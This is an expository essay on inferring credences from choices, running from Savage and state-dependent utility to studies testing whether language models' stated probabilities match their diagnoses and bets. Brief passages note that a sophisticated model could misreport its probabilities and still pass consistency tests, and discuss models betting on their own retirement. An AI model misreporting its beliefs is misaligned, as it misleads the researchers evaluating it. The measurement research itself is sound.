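The statistician Leonard Savage published a theory in 1954 that derives credences and utilities together from choices. Its third and fourth postulates restrict how preferences can vary between states. The third requires an agent that prefers $100 to $50 outright to keep that preference when its choice affects the payout only if D occurs. The fourth requires that the size of the prize not affect which event the agent would rather bet on. Together with the other postulates, they guarantee that some utility function that is the same in every state fits the agent's choices, and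 Savage attributes to the agent the credences that go with it.

The economist Robert Aumann objected in a private exchange with Savage that began with Aumann's letter of 8 January 1971 (Aumann, 1987). His example was a man betting on whether his wife will survive an operation. Baccelli works out four versions of the example. In all four, the man's utility equals his dollars if she lives. The table adds the matching probability for her death that a researcher would find using an urn unrelated to the operation.

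| Utility of *x* dollars if she dies | His credence in her death | Matching probability | Do his choices reveal the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| √*x* | 0.50 | 0.25 for a $9 prize, 0.09 for $100 | Yes, the figure changes with the prize |
| −*x* | 0.33 | None, he refuses even a free ticket | Yes |
| The same for every *x* | 0.50 | 0 | No |
| *x*/2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | No |

Varying the prize and offering a free ticket would detect the husbands in the top two rows, who violate the fourth and third postulates respectively. The other two satisfy all of Savage's postulates. One would be so devastated by his wife's death that money would no longer matter to him, so Savage's method would imply that he thinks her death impossible.

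Savage replied that the outcomes needed a fuller description, such as "$50 and the operation has failed". Baccelli raises two objections. The agent would then have to rank impossible options, including one that delivers "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even when the operation fails. Savage's fix would also exclude state-dependent utility by definition, although insurance economists routinely study it. Savage conceded that the problem was serious but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along", as quoted in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022).

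### A constant utility that fits is not proof

An agent's utility can vary across states even if a utility function that is constant across states fits all of its choices. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed this in 1990 using prizes in different currencies.

For example, suppose that next month a dollar will buy either 100 yen or 200 yen. An agent is indifferent between winning $1 if the rate is 100 and winning $1 if it is 200. If a dollar is worth the same to the agent at both rates, its credence in each rate is 0.5. But the agent must also be indifferent between winning 100 yen if the rate is 100 and winning 200 yen if it is 200, because these are the same prizes. If a *yen* is worth the same to the agent at both rates, its credence in a rate of 100 is two thirds. Both readings fit every choice, and each holds the value of one currency constant, so we can't tell from the choices which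 currency has the constant value.

If a researcher rewards a model's bets on a flood with donations to flood relief, the reward is worth more if the flood happens, because the donations then do more good. Points seem safer, but the researcher is still assuming that they are worth the same whether or not the flood happens.

### When caring about an event distorts a bet

As with Ramsey's coin, a model can dislike an event without this distorting its bets on it. If D lowers the model's utility by a fixed amount B and doesn't change how much utility the prize adds, B cancels when the model compares two tickets. Its matching probability then equals its credence, even if D is the death of a million people. If utility is also linear in points, the ticket's price measures the credence accurately too.

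Distortion arises when D changes what an *extra* point is worth. Let the prize be worth *k* times as much if D occurs as it is otherwise. The ticket on D is then worth *pk*, and an urn ticket with a stated chance *s* is worth *s* × (*pk* + 1 − *p*). They are equally good when

*s* = *pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*).

With a credence of 0.2 and a *k* of 2, the matching probability is 0.4/1.2, or 0.33. The researcher infers odds that are *k* times the model's true odds.

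| *k* | Inferred when the truth is 0.05 | Inferred when the truth is 0.2 | Inferred when the truth is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

Finding the matching probability for a ticket that pays if D is false doesn't expose the error. When *k* is 2 and the credence in D is 0.2, the matching probabilities are 0.33 for D and 0.67 for not-D, which sum to 1 as they should.

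A fixed harm can also produce a *k* if it takes points away. Suppose a model has 1,000 points, would lose 900 of them if D occurred, and its utility is the square root of its total. A 100-point prize adds 4.1 to its utility if D occurs and only 1.5 if it doesn't, so a credence of 0.2 gives a matching probability of 0.40, because the ticket works as insurance. If utility were linear in points, the figure would be 0.20, but it is simpler to write prompts in which the event doesn't affect the model's balance.

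### Reluctance to profit from a disaster

A model may value points equally with or without an outbreak, so that *k* is 1, and still dislike a ticket that wins because people die. Suppose that it dislikes taking the ticket as much as losing 5 points, its utility is linear and its credence is 0.2. The 100-point ticket is then worth 15 points to it, which gives a matching probability of 0.15. A 1,000-point ticket is worth 195 points, which gives 0.195. Larger prizes therefore reduce this distortion, but they do not affect one caused by a constant *k*.

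The reluctance might instead grow with the winnings, so that points won through deaths count for half. The matching probability for a ticket on an outbreak is then 0.10 at any prize. Winnings from a ticket on *no* outbreak count in full, so its matching probability is 0.80 and the two total only 0.90. If points were worth half as much in an outbreak whatever ticket paid them, the matching probabilities would be 0.11 and 0.89, which total 1. A total below 1 is therefore some evidence of reluctance, although ambiguity aversion and incoherent credences can also cause it.

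For a model that is only reluctant, the researcher can infer a credence from the ticket on no outbreak and subtract it from 1, which gives the correct 0.20 if the model's credences are coherent. This doesn't work when *k* differs from 1, because *k* distorts the credences inferred from both tickets.

An outright refusal to bet gives no price from which to infer a credence, so recording it as a credence of zero would be a mistake. The refusal may not even show a strong feeling about the outcome, since Claude Opus 5.5's refusals in the autonomy story that Mikaelson and colleagues used depended heavily on which option came first.

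### Letting someone influence the event

The economist Jacques Drèze proposed learning about state-dependent utility from agents who can affect an event they bet on. Such influence usually makes beliefs harder to measure. In Drèze's example, an archer who wins $100 for missing a target may miss on purpose. But an agent's willingness to make an event more likely also shows how it values the world with the event compared to the world without it.

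To see how this could reveal *k*, suppose a point is worth 2 units of utility if D occurs and 1 if it doesn't, and D itself lowers utility by 100. If the agent will have 50 points with D and none without it, both outcomes have a utility of 0, so the agent is indifferent to making D more likely. If it will have 100 points either way, both outcomes have a utility of 100 and it is again indifferent. The 50 extra points with D are therefore worth as much as the 100 extra points without it, so *k* is 2. A matching probability of 0.33 means odds of 1 to 2. Dividing by *k* gives odds of 1 to 4, or a credence of 0.2.

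The agent must be able to affect the event, and exerting that influence must be neither burdensome nor appealing in itself. Baccelli points out that the husband has no influence over the operation. Decision theorists also tend to regard such influence as incompatible with Savage's framework, though Baccelli argues that it need not be in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (2019). The practical obstacle is greater for a language model, which may well refuse a prompt that offers it the power to start an outbreak, even in fiction.

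In 2021, Tsakas gave the influence to the researcher instead. After measuring the matching probability, the researcher offers one more choice, between two coin tosses. With a protective action, such as funding vaccines that make an outbreak less likely, the options would be:

- **Together:** heads brings both the prize and the vaccines, and tails brings neither.
- **Apart:** heads brings only the prize, and tails brings only the vaccines.

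Each option has an even chance of bringing the vaccines, so the badness of the outbreak affects both equally. The options differ only in whether the prize comes with the vaccines, when an outbreak is less likely. If *k* is 2 and the vaccines lower the model's credence from 0.2 to 0.1, the prize is worth 1.2 without them and 1.1 with them, so the model chooses "apart". The researcher can infer from that choice that the matching probability is too high. Choosing "together" would mean that it is too low, and indifference would mean that it is accurate. The researcher learns only the direction of the error, but doesn't need to know how well the vaccines work.

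### Stating the probability of the event itself

Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, ask the agent to choose as if the event had a given probability. In their example, a football fan chooses between going to the stadium and watching on television, supposing a 15% chance of rain. The stated probability replaces the fan's own credence, so the choices reveal how much each outcome is worth to the fan in each kind of weather. A consistency axiom requires the fan to rank the outcomes within each kind of weather the same way when no probability is given.

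For an outbreak, assuming that utility is linear in points, the researcher could ask two questions:

1. Suppose an outbreak has a 50% chance. How many points if there is no outbreak are as good as 100 points if there is one? A model with a *k* of 2 answers 200.
2. Without that supposition, how many points if there is no outbreak are as good as 100 points if there is one? With a credence of 0.2, the same model answers 50, because 0.2 × 2 × 100 = 0.8 × 50.

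The first answer gives *k*, and the odds of an outbreak are then 50/(2 × 100), or 1 to 4.

The main objection is that the theory needs some comparisons between options that no one could actually choose between. The fan has to rank watching in the stadium in the rain against watching at home in sunshine, but no one can choose the weather. Karni and Schmeidler accept that such a choice is hard to imagine. They reply that people do choose between different probabilities of the same event, as when a traveller cancels a flight in bad weather and so changes the chance of dying. Baccelli still questions what these preferences mean, because a rational agent acts on one set of beliefs and never chooses between options that assume conflicting beliefs. The objection applies less to the 50% question, since an outbreak is equally likely under both of its options.

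Relying on a single stated probability is risky. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* reports that a related system, which selects one arbitrary auxiliary probability, doesn't guarantee a unique credence, while Karni and Schmeidler's does. Changing the stated chance also helps check whether a language model is ignoring it. If the model uses its own credence of 0.2 in both questions, it answers 50 both times. The researcher then infers a *k* of 0.5 and a credence of 0.5, which is just the chance stated in the prompt. If the prompt stated an 80% chance instead, the inferred credence would be 0.8.

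### Betting on the evidence instead

Tsakas's proxy method needs neither a hypothetical probability for the event nor an estimate of *k*. He illustrates the problem with a woman who has a credence of 0.1 that her paralysed husband will recover. Money is worth 81 times as much to her if he does. She will pay at most $10,000 for insurance that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed, so an observer who assumes that money is worth the same to her in both cases would infer a credence of 0.9 in his recovery.

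Now suppose that he enters a drug trial, with an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which one he took. Bets on the placebo can therefore measure two of her credences without distortion: 0.125 that he took it if he recovers, and 0.75 that he took it if he doesn't. Let *r* be her credence that he recovers in the trial. The two figures have to average out to the known chance of a placebo:

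0.125*r* + 0.75(1 − *r*) = 0.5, so *r* = 0.4.

Her credence that he takes the placebo and recovers is 0.4 × 0.125, or 0.05. Dividing by the 0.5 chance of a placebo gives 0.1, her credence that he recovers if given the placebo. A placebo changes nothing, so this is also her credence that he would recover without the trial.

A researcher can also use evidence of uncertain reliability in place of a drug trial. For example, the researcher could tell a model that a report predicts an outbreak, and that the report is equally likely to have come from an informed epidemiologist or a random text generator. The model then chooses between two tickets that can win only if there is an outbreak. One also requires that the report came from the generator, and the other requires a red ball from an urn. Points won in an outbreak are worth the same on either ticket, so *k* cancels. The researcher repeats the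 comparison with tickets that can win only if there is no outbreak. If the matching probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8, the same calculation gives an *r* of 0.5 and a credence of 0.2.

The method replaces the assumption that the model has no stake in the outbreak with the assumption that it doesn't care who wrote the report once it knows whether there was an outbreak. The new assumption is easier to defend because the researcher can choose a proxy to suit the event. The model also has to accept that the chance is even, treat a random report as uninformative and update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Tsakas suggests using additional data to correct for other ways of updating. A reluctance to profit from deaths also tends to cancel, since the model could profit from them with either ticket in the first comparison, but it might refuse both tickets.

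Measurement errors distort the inferred credence more when the evidence is weak. In the example, the epidemiologist's report would raise the model's credence to 0.8. If the researcher measures the first matching probability as 0.25 instead of 0.20, the inferred credence is 0.27. If the report would raise the credence only to 0.3, an error of the same size changes the inferred credence from 0.20 to 0.36. It would be sensible to try the procedure first on neutral facts, such as the depth of a lake, where its result should agree with an ordinary matching probability.

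### What is known about language models

Models show preferences over the kinds of events a researcher might want to ask about. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between pairs of described outcomes and fitted utilities to the answers. Larger models gave more coherent answers. The rankings in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* are further evidence of such preferences.

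Neither study measured how far such preferences distort credences inferred from bets, and neither did the betting experiments by Smolin and Wilder or by Mikaelson and colleagues. Researchers cannot calculate the distortion from the fitted utilities, because those measure how good or bad an outcome is, which is the fixed amount B that cancels. A model could rank an outbreak below every other outcome and still bet on it accurately. The distortion depends on *k*, and measuring *k* requires choices that combine the event with different numbers of points, like the 50% question above.

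A bet on the model's own retirement may be more vulnerable than a bet on an outbreak. If the model treats points as something it will use later, they lose most of their value once the developer retires it. With a *k* of 0.1, a credence of 0.6 in retirement gives a matching probability of 0.13, so the model seems to think retirement is much less likely than it does. If it treats points as a score in a game, *k* may be 1 and the bet accurate. Paying the prize to someone unaffected by the retirement would reduce the problem, provided the model cares about that person's winnings.

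Without an estimate of *k*, a researcher can still report a range of credences. If it is reasonable to assume that *k* lies between 0.5 and 2, a matching probability of 0.33 implies a credence between 0.2 and 0.5. Changes in credence are easier to measure than its level. Suppose a model's matching probability for an outbreak rises from 0.33 to 0.5 after it reads a news report, so the matching odds double from 1:2 to 1:1. As long as the report didn't change what points are worth in an outbreak, the model's credence odds have also doubled, whatever the value of *k*.

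## Checking stated probabilities against choices without assuming a utility function

The methods described so far infer a model's credence from its choices, and each assumes something about what the prizes are worth. Yamin and colleagues instead start with a probability the model has reported and test whether it could be the credence behind the model's choices, without assuming a utility function. The test needs a sample of cases with known outcomes and, for each case, a reported probability and a choice made in a separate conversation.

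### The sufficiency test

If a model's stated probability reflects all the information the model has about an outcome, the model's choice should add no further information about that outcome. Suppose a model states a 30% chance of heart disease for each of 100 patients, then diagnoses 40 of them as ill and 60 as healthy. If 12 of the 40 and 18 of the 60 have the disease, the rate is 30% in both groups and the stated probabilities pass this test. If 20 of the 40 and 10 of the 60 have it, the rates are 50% and 17%, so the diagnoses reflect information that the stated probabilities left out.

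The report doesn't need to be accurate to pass the test. If only 10% of each group had the disease, the model would be overestimating the risk, but its diagnoses would still add no information.

An unusual utility function can't explain a failure. Such a function gives a value to each combination of diagnosis and true condition. Two patients with the same credence therefore have the same expected utility for each diagnosis, and the model is equally likely to diagnose either one as ill. A cautious model might diagnose 80 of the 100 as ill and a bold one only 10, but neither would be better than chance at picking out those who are ill. This also covers state-dependent utility, because the function lets the value of a diagnosis depend on whether the patient is ill.

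It also holds for agents described by prospect theory, for the same reason. A reference point, loss aversion and probability weighting all change how much the agent values each diagnosis, but that value still depends on the patient only through the agent's credence, so the probability of each choice does too.

The argument fails if the model values outcomes differently from patient to patient. Suppose it reports 30% for both young and old patients, when the true rates are 20% and 40%. If it considers a missed diagnosis worse in an old patient, it will diagnose more old patients as ill, and its diagnoses will predict the disease. Yamin and colleagues exclude such utilities because a utility function that could vary freely from case to case could fit any pattern of choices. They treat whatever predicts the outcome as part of the model's belief. This convention is reasonable, but it means that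 a model may fail the test because of something we would ordinarily call a value.

Random variation in the reports can also cause a failure. Suppose a model has accurate credences of 0.4 for half its patients and 0.6 for the rest, and diagnoses illness when its credence is above 0.5. If each report is 0.1 above or below the credence, a report of 0.5 can come from either group. Among patients with that report, 60% of those diagnosed as ill have the disease, compared with 40% of the others. This difference arises without the model concealing anything, and averaging several reports for each patient would reduce it.

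### The monotonicity test

Choices should also shift in a consistent direction as the reported probability of illness rises. If the only options are to diagnose the patient as ill or healthy, the share of "ill" diagnoses should never fall. The clinical tasks also allowed deferring the decision, which could become more or less common as the reported probability rises. Yamin and colleagues therefore give each action a score between 0 and 1 for how much more valuable it is when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy. The choices pass if some set of scores makes the average score rise with the reported probability.

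For example, a model might make these choices:

| Reported probability | Healthy | Defer | Ill | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.17 |
| Middling | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.54 |
| High | 0% | 20% | 80% | 0.91 |

The last column uses scores of 0 for "healthy", 0.57 for deferring and 1 for "ill". The average rises by 0.37 at each step, and no other scores would make the smallest rise larger, so the model's margin is 0.37. A negative margin would mean that the average falls at some step whatever scores the researcher picks.

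### Four clinical tasks

Yamin and colleagues ran both tests on four tasks, which covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. The first two tasks used real patient or survey data, and a paediatric expert constructed the probabilities for the other two. They tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. They gave each model 200 cases per task and repeated each case five times.

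To measure the size of a violation, the researchers predicted the outcome from the report alone, then from the report and the choice together. The table shows how much adding the choice reduced the mean squared error. In the example where 20 of 40 and 10 of 60 patients were ill, the reduction would be 13%.

| Task | GPT-5, minimal | GPT-5, high | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
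| Heart disease | 18% | 10% | 22% | 15% |
| Infant crying | 6% | 7% | −3% | 11% |
| Fever | 0% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Diabetes | 0% | 1% | 0% | 30% |
| Average | 6% | 5% | 5% | 15% |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. This is fair for three of the tasks but less so for heart disease, where DeepSeek-R1's choices added more than Llama's. Noise probably accounts for some of the violations, since repeated reports on the same case had a standard deviation of about 0.10.

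A separate statistical test rejected sufficiency for all 16 combinations of model and task, including GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on the fever task, where adding the choice did not improve the predictions. The five repetitions of a case share one outcome, so a test that treats them as separate cases can find a false association. The researchers describe keeping the repetitions together only for the prediction comparison, so its results are safer to rely on.

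The monotonicity margin was clearly positive in nine of the 16 combinations and compatible with zero in six. Only Llama on fever had a clearly negative margin, and it was small (−0.01). On diabetes, no model's margin was clearly above zero. This may be because some models gave almost every patient the same answer, which puts the margin near zero. Such a model also passes the sufficiency test, because a constant answer carries no information. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, which used the same four tasks and models, found that some models almost always deferred. The zeros in the diabetes row are therefore weak evidence that the reports were good.

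The choices in these tasks also resembled verbal reports, because the prompt defined "yes" as meaning that the patient was *likely* to have the condition and gave no payoffs. A model could pass by giving two consistent verbal answers, without showing that it would use the same probability when betting.

Another check that needs no utility function is to change only the scoring rule described in the prompt, which should leave a model's stated probability the same. When the prompt described a squared-error score, Llama's stated probabilities moved by about 0.22, roughly twice their usual variation. The other models' probabilities moved no more than they normally do between repeated answers.

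### Why a pass leaves the number open

Yamin and colleagues prove that if the choices pass both tests, some nearly rational agent that held the reported probabilities would produce the same data. They describe passing as closer to failing to falsify the report than to proving it true, and note that a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport its probabilities and still pass.

Agents with quite different credences could also produce the same data. Suppose a model always reports the square of its credence, so that 0.6 becomes 0.36. Squaring keeps the cases in the same order and loses no information, so if the true credences pass both tests, the squared ones do too. If the model recommends treatment once its credence reaches 0.5, it does so once its report reaches 0.25. A truthful agent that considers a missed illness three times as bad as a false alarm would behave identically. Any other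 rescaling that preserves the order would also pass, given a suitable utility function.

Testing a model's stated probabilities against its choices can rule them out as its real credences. It can't confirm them, because different combinations of credences and utilities can explain the same choices. Comparing the stated probabilities with actual outcomes doesn't solve this, since the model's real credences may be inaccurate.

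*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* makes the opposite trade-off by treating the reports as credences and estimating how bad the model considers each kind of error. For the model that reports the square of its credence, this method would estimate that the model considers a missed illness three times as bad as a false alarm, when it actually considers them equally bad.

The study also found that putting a probability in the prompt changed the estimated costs, even when the number was the model's own earlier report. The models became more decisive, as if the cost of deferring had risen. GPT-5 with high reasoning followed its fitted decision rule in 100% of cases when the prompt included its own probability, up from 75% without it. Using stated-probability lotteries to correct event bets may therefore be unreliable, since the stated number may change how the model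 values the outcomes as well as what it believes.

### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder ask whether a single number per case can predict all 16 of a model's answers about it. The cases were patients who might have kidney disease, players in Werewolf games and the results of social science experiments. The answers were one numerical probability, two choices on five-point scales and 13 yes-or-no decisions.

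Twelve of the decisions formed four matched triplets. In one triplet, the prompts told the model:

- to act if the probability is at least 20%
- that failing to act when the event is true costs four times as much as acting when it is false
- that a bet wins four points if the event is true and loses one if it is false

A risk-neutral agent acts at a credence of 20% or more in all three. The other triplets had thresholds of 33.3%, 10% and 5%.

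The statistical model gives each case a *latent belief* between 0 and 1, inferred from the answers. Numerical reports scatter around the latent belief, and the log-odds of acting increase linearly with the log-odds of the latent belief. For instance, if the log-odds of accepting a bet are 0.8 plus twice the log-odds of the latent belief, the language model accepts half the time at a latent belief of 40%, so its threshold for the bet is 40%. The estimated thresholds can differ from those in the prompts because the fit does not force them to match.

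The researchers predicted all 13 decisions in new cases from the three probability judgements, then the judgements from the decisions. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. Adding a second latent number or allowing more flexible curves did not detectably improve the predictions.

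Smolin and Wilder also ran a version of the sufficiency test that used the latent belief instead of a single report. For the most capable models, the decisions added little information about the outcome beyond the latent belief, and average violations were below 5% of the outcome's base rate. Because the latent belief combines 16 answers, noise in any one report is less likely to make the test fail.

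These results are good evidence that strong models' reports and decisions rank cases in a common order, but weaker evidence about risk attitudes. A model that accepts 2:1 bets only when the probability of winning is above 50%, instead of 33%, still accepts them on the likelier cases, so the order is as easy to predict as before. Evidence about the confound between belief and value has to come from the thresholds at which models accept bets.

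### What a raised betting threshold can mean

Smolin and Wilder plot the thresholds of Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.6 Terra. Terra's thresholds were closest to the instructed values, and the raised thresholds for bets appeared mainly in weaker models.

Suppose a model's estimated threshold for the 2:1 bet is 40%. Loss aversion could explain this with a λ of 1.33, and so could a utility curve with an exponent of about 0.58 for both gains and losses. The other bets would tell these two apart:

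| Bet | No loss aversion or curvature | Loss aversion only | Curvature only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 33% | 40% | 40% |
| 4:1 | 20% | 25% | 31% |
| 9:1 | 10% | 13% | 22% |
| 19:1 | 5% | 7% | 15% |

But the latent belief is on the same scale as the model's numerical reports, so errors in the reports can produce exactly the same thresholds. A risk-neutral model matches the loss-aversion column if the odds it reports are always 1.33 times the odds it bets on. It matches the curvature column if its reports are too close to 50%, with log-odds only 0.58 times those of its credence. Even with perfectly measured thresholds for all four bets, the observer can't tell whether the model dislikes risk or reports probabilities that are too high.

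The triplets narrow down the possible reasons for a raised threshold. When the model is told to act above 20%, a utility function over points plays no role. If the model reported probabilities above its actual credences and based every decision on those credences, its thresholds would rise in all three framings. A rise only in the bets therefore suggests that the model has a particular attitude to betting.

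It doesn't prove this, because the model might use different probabilities for different prompts. When asked to compare a probability with 20%, it may write down the same inflated figure that it reports, but rely on a lower credence when it bets. The thresholds would again rise only for bets.

Position bias could also affect the thresholds, because the option to act was always listed first and labelled A. A bias toward that position or label would lower all the thresholds. As with switching points, the shift is larger when choices respond only weakly to belief. If a weak model's choices respond less to belief under one framing than under another, the same bias could create a gap between the thresholds in the two framings.

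### Choices that would separate the explanations

A few more questions would help. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the model with a 40% threshold on the 2:1 bet, if that explanation is the only cause. "Inflated reports" means the reported odds are 1.33 times the odds the model bets on.

| Additional choice | Loss aversion | Curved utility | Inflated reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated chance needed to accept a 2:1 lottery | 40% | 40% | 33% |
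| Report needed to prefer a ticket for 3 points over a sure 1 point | 33% | 53% | 40% |
| Highest report at which it accepts a 2:1 bet *against* the event | 60% | 60% | 73% |
| Matching probability when the report is 40% | 40% | 40% | 33% |

The ticket for three points is the version of the original bet in which the model cannot lose points. The three predictions for it all differ, so it is the most useful single addition. But the test assumes that the model measures both options from zero, and a mixture of causes could produce any figure between the predictions.

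Smolin and Wilder offered bets only on the event, so adding a bet against it would help distinguish loss aversion from inflated reports. Loss aversion would make a model bet less often on both sides than its reports imply, whereas inflated reports would make it bet less often on the event and more often against it. Comparing the two sides wouldn't detect reports that are too close to 50%, because these affect both sides in the same way. The stated-chance lottery and the matching probability would detect them, for example by showing that a report of 40% corresponds to a credence of 33%.

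In the first and last rows, a dislike of unknown odds would produce the same figures as inflated reports. But it would make the model less willing to bet on either side, so the highest report for the bet against the event would be about 60% rather than 73%.

### How far the result extends

If a strong model's thresholds match the instructions in all three framings, the simplest explanation is that it estimates a probability, applies the stated rule and values points linearly. The model could still be loss averse, but only if its stated probabilities were too low by exactly the amount needed to hide this at all four odds and in every domain. A researcher can therefore reasonably interpret the model's small bets for points without a large correction for risk aversion.

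These results are weaker evidence about other models and other bets. The nine models included two from the GPT-5.6 family but no Claude or Gemini model, and Mikaelson and colleagues found Claude Opus 5 strongly risk-averse in several realistic stories. No bet could lose more than one point or win more than 19, and the lottery evidence suggests that risk aversion grows with larger stakes. All the events had two possible outcomes, each prompt asked for a single decision, and the models reasoned in writing before answering. A model that must answer immediately or plan over many steps may behave differently.

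Small models can be far less consistent. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* tested six models with at most 12 billion parameters in 20 domains and described the payoffs in eight ways, including as bets. When the models answered without reasoning, each model's decisions contradicted the probability it gave in the same answer between a quarter and a half of the time. Adding payoffs to the prompt also shifted the models' probabilities by 0.16 to 0.24 beyond sampling noise. Some of the contradictions may reflect risk aversion, since the study counts any departure from maximizing expected value as an error.

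Written reasoning cut the error rate to between 5% and 8% for Gemma 4 12B and the two larger Qwen3.5 models. Training the models to act on their own reported probabilities also reduced errors. But the models trained to answer without reasoning still erred in 16% to 43% of decisions when the payoffs took a form absent from their training. If a model's reports and choices agree in one kind of bet, that is therefore only limited evidence that they will agree in another, at least for models of this size.
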